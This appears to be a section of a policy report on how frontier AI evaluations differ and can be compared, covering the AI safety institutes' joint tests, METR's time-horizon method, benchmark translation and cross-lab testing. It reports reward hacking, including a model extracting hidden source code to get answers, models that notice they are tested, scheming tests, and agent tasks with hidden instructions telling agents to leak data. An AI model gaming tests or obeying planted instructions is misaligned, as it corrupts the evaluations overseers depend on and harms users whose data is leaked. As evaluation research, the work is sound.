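The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) presents the exercise as a proof of concept for the Network. The institutes used two tests that had little to do with danger: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes some questions that can't be answered from the text. They knew both tests were probably too easy by then, but they wanted to learn how to test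 together.

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The model still scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's.

To find out why, the institutes shared their code and output logs, read transcripts and debugged the code together, and had their experts meet weekly during the exercise. They traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. Once they had aligned these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% and its share of wrong answers fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about three in five of the model's apparent mistakes came from the set-up.

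The SQuAD2.0 scores differed for another reason.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

F1 combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt for this test. Nobody had made a mistake, and there was no single correct score to agree on. As one remedy, the institutes tried reporting the whole range of scores across prompting strategies.

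These are early results from an old model, so they don't show how much two evaluations of a 2026 model's hacking skills would differ. But the teams were unusually well placed to find out why their results differed, because the model and the tests were public and both teams wanted to agree. Two competitors with private tests would find this much harder.

### The same prompts in ten languages

The Network's second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. Singapore's institute tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Members translated more than 6,000 of them. A third model, and then people who knew the language,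 judged whether each response was acceptable.

The judge and the human evaluators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. They disagreed on 5% or less in four of the ten languages.

The Japanese team's detailed results show what such disagreement can do to a comparison. They cover 400 responses from each model.

| | People found unacceptable | The judge found unacceptable |
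|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 (20%) | 41 (10%) |
| Model 2 | 30 (7.5%) | 11 (3%) |

People also rejected every response that the judge rejected, so the judge's only errors on this point were accepting responses that people rejected. A flawed method can be good enough for ranking models but unsuitable for applying a threshold. The judge alone would have correctly identified the safer model, but a regulator that allowed up to 15% unacceptable responses would have passed Model 1 on the judge's figures and failed it on the people's.

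Translating the prompts sometimes changed the test. One prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy", which made the request sound harmless. Another concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's work, which had expired in Canada, where the Cantonese reviewers worked. Reviewers also applied different standards. The French and English reviewers disagreed about two similar answers on disabling copyright controls because only the French reviewer thought the details were specific enough to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, so differences between reviewers could explain at most a fifth.

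### Judging what agents do

In its third exercise, the Network moved on to testing agents and split the work into two parts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers both. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, while in others the request was innocent but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send private data to a stranger. The tools were simulated so that mistakes could do no real harm.

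In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two models acted as agents and two others as judges. One judge disagreed with people about 23% of the time on average, with a range of 15% to 36% across languages. The other disagreed about 28% of the time on average, with a range of 23% to 41%.

Judging an agent is harder than judging an answer because the judge has to follow a chain of actions. Some agents started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask for a detail. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished. Better method may also explain part of the increase since the second exercise. Reviewers in that exercise could see the judge's verdicts, which may have swayed them, so in the third the organisers kept the verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet.

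The disagreement rate alone doesn't show how wrong a score is. People rated one agent, Model A, as behaving safely in about 46% of cases. A judge that disagreed with them on 23% of cases would report 69% if it always erred in the agent's favour, but the correct 46% if its errors went equally in both directions. The two judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people, so evaluators can't apply a correction from one language to another.

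Under the scoring rule, an agent also failed some of the innocent tasks if it could not use the tools, even if it did nothing unsafe. A more skilful agent might therefore get a better safety score without being any more careful.

### Settings that mattered less than expected

In the other half of the third exercise, the UK led tests of hacking. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models, Model E and Model F, on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

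The choice of benchmark had a very large effect on success, but most other changes made little difference. Removing one tool or rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect, and doubling the budget to 5 million tokens hardly helped. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but when given more, it wasted those too.

This tempers the pilot's finding that small differences in method had large effects. But the exercise covered only two models, and both struggled with Cybench, so changing a setting could make little difference on tasks they would fail either way.

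Temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, was the only setting that clearly mattered. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt Model E but not Model F, perhaps because other settings already limited Model F's randomness. UK AISI's summary of the same exercise reverses the two models, with Model F's results getting worse and Model E's largely unaffected. Anyone who relied on the summary alone could adjust the wrong model, so errors in the write-up can make results less comparable even when evaluators agree on every setting.

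The teams also found that the models ran into faults in the test machines, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable in another way, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

### Larger gaps on stronger models

More capable models can make better use of a larger budget, which is why increasing the budget tenfold produced gains of up to 59% on the UK institute's simulated networks. OpenAI also cites CORE-Bench, a public benchmark on which changing the harness altered both the score and the cost.

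Cheating has become an even larger source of disagreement. METR roughly halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 because of reward hacking. In June 2026, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
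|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

All three figures come from the same runs of the same model, but the most generous rule gives an estimate more than 20 times that of the strictest. METR considers none of them robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the existing frontier in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. When a single test doesn't give a reliable result, evaluators may have to rely on a wider range of evidence, which is even harder to compare between developers.

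### How METR changed its test

METR has also measured what happens when an evaluator replaces its own test. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. If *h* is four hours and β is 0.7, the model has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, about 73% for a one-hour task and about 27% for a 16-hour task.

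In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on. At the same time, it switched from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, which the UK institute built. To separate the effects of the two changes on scores, METR ran three models in all four combinations of task set and software.

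| Time horizon, in minutes | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The software made little difference on the new tasks. On the old ones, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, apparently because its prompts and tools suited them. For o3, the choice of tasks mattered more than the software, and its time horizon was more than 20 minutes longer on the new tasks with either software.

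The revision also changed how models compared with one another. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times as long as GPT-4's to 59 times as long, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major harness changes, and some had never been near the frontier. If nobody can run a model any more, evaluators can only translate its old score statistically.

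In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) then examined how much other reasonable choices changed its estimates. Using only METR's private tasks lowered the published estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that the model had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the model was especially good at a small group of them, which involve optimising AI software.

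Trends are more robust than individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. These results are reassuring for estimating how fast AI is improving, but much less so for a developer judging whether a model has crossed a threshold of, say, ten hours.

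METR's suite also ran out of hard tasks, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, said that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Tasks like this may be closer to real research, but another evaluator would need judges with similar taste to reproduce the score.

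### What shared software can fix

Developers and institutes can use common software without adopting a common test. The institutes ran their 2024 pilot on two open-source platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, to learn how to make such tools work together. In the third exercise, Singapore used Moonshot for the tasks on fraud and leaks. For the hacking tasks, the UK institute suggested code that converted each model's messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard format.

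Evaluators who share software can exchange tasks without rebuilding them and read each other's logs. They are also less likely to extract answers differently, as the pilot's teams did. METR's move to Inspect suggests that a useful format can spread without a standards body imposing it.

Two teams that both use Inspect can still choose different prompts, budgets and rules on cheating, and these choices produced several of the largest gaps. Shared software probably makes translation easier without making it unnecessary. It also means that a fault in a platform everyone uses would affect everyone's results.

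### Predicting a score nobody has measured

Statistics can sometimes replace another run. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks from different sources on one scale. The authors, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assume that a model has a single level of ability, *C*, and that each test has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The slope is how sharply scores rise with ability. Then:

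score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

METR uses the same S-shaped curve but measures difficulty by how long a task takes humans. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose a model scores 60% on Developer A's test, which has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1. To find its ability, run the formula backwards:

*C* = 1 + ln(0.6/0.4)/2 ≈ 1.20

Developer B's test has a slope of 1.5 and a difficulty of 1.5. The model's predicted score on it is:

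σ(1.5 × (1.20 − 1.5)) ≈ 0.39, or 39%

So 60% on A's test and 39% on B's represent about the same ability. If B's own model scored 45% on B's test, it would be the more capable model despite its lower published score.

Uncertainty in A's score carries over to the prediction. If A's test had 50 questions, the 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the predicted score on B's test could be anything from about 30% to 51%, even if evaluators knew both tests' slopes and difficulties exactly.

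Nobody can work out those slopes and difficulties unless some models have taken both tests. Suppose Developer A's models have taken only A's test and Developer B's models only B's. Adding 1 to both the difficulty of B's test and the ability of every model that took it leaves the formula's scores unchanged, so the results can't show whether B has a hard test and strong models or an easy test and weak ones.

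Scoring one model on both tests helps link them, but many combinations of slope and difficulty could produce its score on B's test. The link requires at least two models of different ability, and more are better because scores are noisy. A third test that both groups of models have taken can also provide the link.

Ho and colleagues therefore kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. This left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On average, the formula explained 81% of the variation between models for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25.

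They also found a formula that converts a model's ability, *C*, into METR's time horizon in minutes, *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58). The table compares the formula's results for five models with METR's measurements.

| Model | Ability (*C*) | Predicted horizon, in minutes | METR, old tasks | METR, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
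| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

For the three OpenAI models, the prediction falls between METR's two measurements, so translation predicted the results of METR's new test about as well as its old test did. Some of these models were probably used to fit the formula, which makes it look more accurate than it is. For Claude Opus 4, the prediction is half of METR's first figure and less than half of its second. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, where Claude models did better than their general ability suggested. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse.

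### When statistical translation fails for safety tests

Ho and colleagues can use a single number for ability because a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming too. Safety evaluations often concern exceptions to this pattern. Suppose a developer removes dangerous biology from the training data of a model with a general ability of 2.5. The formula predicts a score of 82% on a biology test with a slope and difficulty of 1.5 each, but the model scores 30%, so the prediction causes a false alarm. Extra training in hacking could produce the opposite error, which is worse because a prediction from the model's general ability would miss the danger.

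Tests of behaviour and safeguards fit the formula even less well. A developer can add a filter overnight and change how often its product refuses harmful requests without changing the model's ability. Larger models also don't always behave more safely. When South Korea's institute varied model size in the third exercise, larger models generally did better, but one did worse on fraud than a smaller model from the same family. The formula also can't account for a model that detects it is being tested in one evaluation but not in the other.

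Scores near 0% or 100% are another problem, because a small error in the score becomes a large error in estimated ability. If GSM8K had a slope of 2, the faults in one team's set-up that held Singapore's score down to 89.9% would have lowered Llama's estimated ability by 0.52. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances by about 0.55 a year, so the error would have equalled nearly a year of progress. At the low end, few models do well on new, very hard tests, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these tests are, which makes it least reliable for the tests that matter most for a new frontier model.

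Using human working time as the common scale, instead of an abstract ability score, also introduces distortions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 models and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

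Statistical translation is probably most useful for deciding which model to examine first. It is a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

### What records can settle and what needs another run

Many of the differences in these exercises could be resolved without running the model again, provided that somebody had kept the right records.

| What differs | What people can do with full records | When they must run the model again |
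|---|---|---|
| How to count attempts or cheating | Score the attempts again under another rule | When too few valid attempts remain |
| Software that reads the answers | Apply the corrected software to the saved text | When a length limit cut the answer off |
| The judge | Give the transcripts to another judge, or to people | Rarely |
| The budget | Calculate the score at a smaller budget | To learn the score at a larger one |
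| Faults in the test machines | Find the affected tasks and leave them out | To learn whether the model could have solved them |
| Prompts, tools or harness | See what was different | To measure how much difference it made |
| The tasks | Estimate, if enough models took both tests | For a reliable score |

The third exercise shows how this works for token budgets. From records of runs with up to 5 million tokens, the analysts calculated what the success rate would have been at limits as low as 10,000, counting an attempt as a success only if the model had solved the task within the lower limit. This assumes that telling a model about a lower limit wouldn't change its approach. The records can't show what a model would have done with more tokens than it had, so an evaluator who expects others to make comparisons should test at a large budget and record how many tokens the model had used when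 it solved each task.

METR also published the data behind both versions of its test, so outsiders could check its analysis without access to any model. ErnestScribbler still had to ask METR for more data to test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the estimated doubling time could be wrong.

The evaluation described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* takes far more work. Staff connect to the model, choose a harness and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. The model then attempts each task in the main set six times, for around 1,000 runs in all. These should take about a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs repair. Software and staff search the runs for reward hacking, and several people review the suspicious ones. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, even though METR knows its own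 tasks well.

Suppose five developers each have one new model and one private test. Running every model on every rival's test would take 20 extra evaluations, or 20 to 40 weeks of work for one team at METR's pace. Running all five models on one common test, in addition to their developers' own, would take five extra evaluations, or five to ten weeks. One team doing the evaluations one at a time could finish two to four in the 30 days that Hassabis would allow before a release.

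The burden of translation, *t* in the simple model of compatibility, is therefore small for differences that can be reconciled using records and large for differences in harness or tasks. If records were complete, anyone could apply their own scoring rule, so there would be much less reason to adopt a common one. There would still be reason to have some tasks in common.

To make scores on their private tests more comparable, developers could each run the same three or four publicly available models on their own test and publish the scores without revealing any questions. The models would have to be fairly strong and differ in ability, since a model that scores 0% on a hard test gives no useful information about it. They would also have to stay available, which is easier to guarantee for models that anyone can download than for those a developer can withdraw.

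## What labs and safety institutes have gained by sharing evaluations

Developers could keep their own formats and still make results comparable by running their tests on one another's models, or by having one outside body test all their models. Companies and governments have tried both, so there is some evidence on how far sharing evaluations can replace a common format.

### Two rivals test each other's models

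In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. All six models were already public. OpenAI (2025) tested the Claude models through Anthropic's public API and usually left their step-by-step reasoning on. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards because they would have interfered with the tests.

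Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. In Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI's tests had mixed results.

| What OpenAI tested | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the system's instructions when a user contradicts them | Best of all | o3 slightly behind, the others further back |
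| Resisting jailbreaks (tricks to get past a model's training) | Weaker than o3 and o4-mini | o3 and o4-mini stronger |
| Not making things up | Refused to answer up to 70% of the time | o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more |
| Not scheming | Sonnet 4 among the best, Opus 4 worse with reasoning on than off | o3 among the best, o4-mini weak |

Some of Anthropic's tests gave OpenAI information on subjects it had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". But the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched ones OpenAI was already working on, so much of the gain was confirmation from an outside lab with no reason to be lenient. The results also came too late to inform any decision about releasing these six models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that August.

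OpenAI warned that it was not aiming for exact comparisons. It knew its own models far better than it knew Claude, and it ran its usual tests with few adjustments. The two companies also structure developer messages (instructions from whoever builds a product on the model) differently, so OpenAI left out the tests that relied on them. OpenAI's automatic grader made mistakes in one jailbreak scenario, and once OpenAI allowed for them, Claude did about as well as o3.

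The test of conflicting instructions had a subtler problem. OpenAI's testers had found the hostile prompts by working with particular OpenAI models, then reused them on other models. OpenAI therefore expected Claude to do well on them.

Two developers can partly correct this bias by each trying its attacks on the other's model. Suppose Developer A's testers collect 100 attacks that work on A's model, and 10 of them also work on B's. B's model looks ten times as safe only because the testers kept the attacks that worked on A's. Suppose B's testers then collect 100 attacks that work on B's model, and 30 of them also work on A's. The fair comparison, which requires both tests, is between the 10% and the 30%, since each figure comes from attacks found on the other model. It suggests that A's model is easier to attack, unless B's testers were better at finding attacks that work across models.

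Sharing evaluations doesn't settle which score to use, though. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions, answers 15 correctly and gets 15 wrong, while another refuses 10, answers 50 correctly and gets 40 wrong. The first looks more honest if the score is the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is 15% for the first and 40% for the second. The second looks more honest if the score covers only the questions each model answered, because it got 44% of those wrong and the first got 50% wrong. Two companies could therefore run the same test on both models, grade every answer the same way and still publish opposite rankings.

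News coverage also leaves out caveats. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) groups the Claude models with o3 and o4-mini as resistant to jailbreaks, although OpenAI had found Claude less resistant than both.

OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more shared software and standardisation to make later rounds easier. Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and it is not clear whether they have repeated it. One round with public models can't show how much rivals would reveal about a model before its release, when disclosure matters most.

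### Handing models to governments

A government institute that runs its own tests on every developer's models acts as the hub in the earlier model of compatibility. It doesn't need developers to adopt a common format, because its tests provide one. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its UK counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing each with models from the other company.

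Developers may share more than a model, as OpenAI did when it supplied malicious requests for the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5. What happens to the findings depends partly on who they are for. The institute's mission, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. A minister can act on unpublished findings, but outsiders depend on what the institute publishes and what the developer chooses to include in its model report.

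The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI in general, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). CAISSI is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

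Since June 2026 the US has also had a separate route for testing hacking ability. Under Executive Order 14409, national security agencies build a classified benchmark, and any model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers to make such a model available for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

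So the US may soon have a common cyber test that almost nobody can use. The agencies could rank the models they receive, but foreign regulators could not, and outside experts could not check the ranking. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She wants the assessments done by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for funding. That would make errors easier to catch while keeping the test questions secret.

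| Exchange | What the evaluator gets | When | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Public models with some safeguards relaxed | After release | Both companies' findings |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models that reach a classified threshold | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Neither the benchmark nor the threshold |
| The Network's joint tests | Mostly models that anyone can download | After release | Detailed reports on method |
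| Embedded evaluators, on the AI Evaluator Forum's terms | The same access as senior staff who do similar work | During development and after | Findings and evidence, after limited redaction |

The first and third exchanges produced the most public knowledge about methods, but they came too late to affect a release. The American scheme takes place early enough to do so, though it reveals less about methods publicly.

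All of these exchanges also depend on the developer's consent, and a developer that dislikes an institute's methods can usually decline to take part. The White House plan that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026 does not change this, because its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Given the institutes' work, however, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) goes too far in saying that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select.

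### AEF-1 and the evaluator's working conditions

Readers of a favourable outside evaluation want to know how independent the evaluator was. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, sets minimum conditions for that independence but leaves the tasks, scoring and thresholds to the evaluator.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises what the standard requires. Evaluators must be able to ask the model any question and, ideally, examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They choose the scope, the methods and how to present the results. A checklist covers conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum says METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to adopt the standard.

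AEF-1 makes evaluators' circumstances easier to compare, which helps readers decide how much to trust each evaluator. It does much less to make their results comparable. Someone also has to judge what counts as enough, and people could reasonably disagree about whether METR's ten days with Claude Mythos 5.1 were enough.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks the rules on conflicts of interest have many gaps. One question on the checklist is whether any evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

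One of the people who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No". Bak-Coleman's evidence appears to come from METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers more than the question required. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer and disclosed nothing more.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator. It does not expressly bar a rival developer from doing so, though the evaluator must disclose a rival's stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire's work, but a clear rule on control by rivals would prevent suspicion.

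The Forum could fix these gaps by adding a few questions to the form. An evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to deal with, because it affects even people with no shares or job offer, and disclosing it changes nothing. The remedy has to come from outside the form, such as a funder that pays evaluators regardless of what they find, or a law that requires developers to give them access.

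A contract can deal with some of the other pressures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper, recommends that both sides agree on access, security, independence and legal protection before the review begins, because a developer might otherwise restrict access during the review or stop evaluators from following up a worrying result. The security terms also need care, because company-managed laptops and activity logs protect trade secrets, but a developer that controls the evaluators' notes can influence their conclusions.

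### What companies do with the findings

Even a well-run exchange improves safety only if somebody acts on the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, reviewed 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 findings met the paper's criteria for significant risk.

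For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, the researchers identified no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and said that the finding had prompted it. The researchers also found that governments had made some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, but only one case involved binding action.

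The 86% figure is better read as the share of warnings for which outsiders can't tell what happened than as the share that companies ignored. A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a fix without crediting the outsider, would count as not responding. Companies also have reasons to stay silent, since describing a fix can help attackers and crediting a critic can embarrass the company. The lack of information is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on exchange, because an institute that can't see whether its last finding led to a fix has no good way to decide what to test next.

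Getting companies to act on more findings would probably be easier than improving the tests enough to achieve the same gain. Suppose outside tests find ten serious dangers a year and companies act on 14% of them, the documented rate, which gives 1.4 fixes. Better tests that found 15 dangers would raise this to 2.1, but a duty to respond that raised the rate to 50% would give five fixes with the old tests. The gain would be much smaller if companies already fix most problems without saying so publicly. A duty to answer each finding in public would show whether they do, and it would work with any format.

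Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) concerns an earlier step. Leading companies have committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, and the paper addresses how to make the results useful. To illustrate the title's point, suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's model has a hidden dangerous tendency. An evaluator spends six weeks inside the company and finds nothing. If the evaluator's methods would catch such a tendency 90% of the time, the official should lower the estimate to about 2%. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 15%. The access is the same in both cases, so the official can't tell which estimate is right unless the evaluator reports how reliably the methods detect such a tendency.

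That supports common reporting, and perhaps some common tests too. An evaluator who has tried a method on many companies' models knows much more about what the method misses than one who designed it for a single evaluation.

### Who runs the joint tests

A further weakness of exchange between governments is its reliance on the leading institutes for technical work. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the Network's ten members did in its three joint testing exercises, and in all three, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the multilingual exercise, for instance, Singapore ran all the tests on its own platform, wrote the guide for human reviewers and made the calculator for the final figures.

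Among the other members, Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any exercise. Canada translated prompts, reviewed answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Kenya began by reviewing answers in Kiswahili, and in the third exercise it built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. According to the reports, though, the lead institute ran those tasks. It also supplied the scoring tools.

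This division of labour matters because, in the third exercise, the automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice a judge's errors in Kiswahili, but they had no documented means of replacing the judge and rerunning the test. India was not a member, although two of the three languages are Indian. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of labour caused the errors, and the records can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

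Dividing the work also has advantages. If all ten institutes had run every test with their own tools, the exercises would have cost much more and the results would have taken longer to reconcile, as the 2024 pilot showed with only three institutes. But a country could come to depend on results it can't reproduce. A common format would not remove that danger and could increase it, since the same few institutes would probably write the format. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Open-source software could make this cheap for small tests, but long agent tasks would still need computing power that some institutes lack.

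The Network's third joint exercise, from July 2025, appears to be the latest one published. The Network has since turned to written guidance, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that agreement among institutes will make evaluations easier to compare. Members have not settled how flexible a template for outside evaluators' reports should be, or what evaluators should share. After their exchanges, both the institutes and the two companies wanted their evaluations to have more in common.

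### A better experiment

By sharing evaluations, labs and safety institutes can get new tests and independent confirmation without a common format. They can also get comparisons between models when one evaluator tests several. However, people outside the arrangement can't get those comparisons from it, and sharing becomes unwieldy when many developers have to test one another. Nobody has yet measured whether a modest common test would provide the same benefits with less effort.

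An experiment could compare developers' own tests with a common test. Several developers would each provide an unreleased model, along with altered versions trained to hide a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. The organisers would know which versions had the hidden skill, but the testers would not. Each developer would run its own tests on its rivals' models, while a safety institute ran one common test on all of them. Everyone would record how long they spent adapting software and how long looking for the skill.

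If the rivals' tests caught many hidden skills that the common test missed, developers should keep exchanging tests, even if doing so is slow. If the common test caught nearly all of those skills and the rivals spent most of their time on software, the case for a common format would be much stronger. The organisers should also ask each developer six months later what it had changed.

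## Whether reporting rules have made developers' reports comparable

Most people who want to compare frontier models can't test them, so they rely on what developers publish. Researchers have graded these publications several times, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have made rules about them.

### Three reports scored against STREAM

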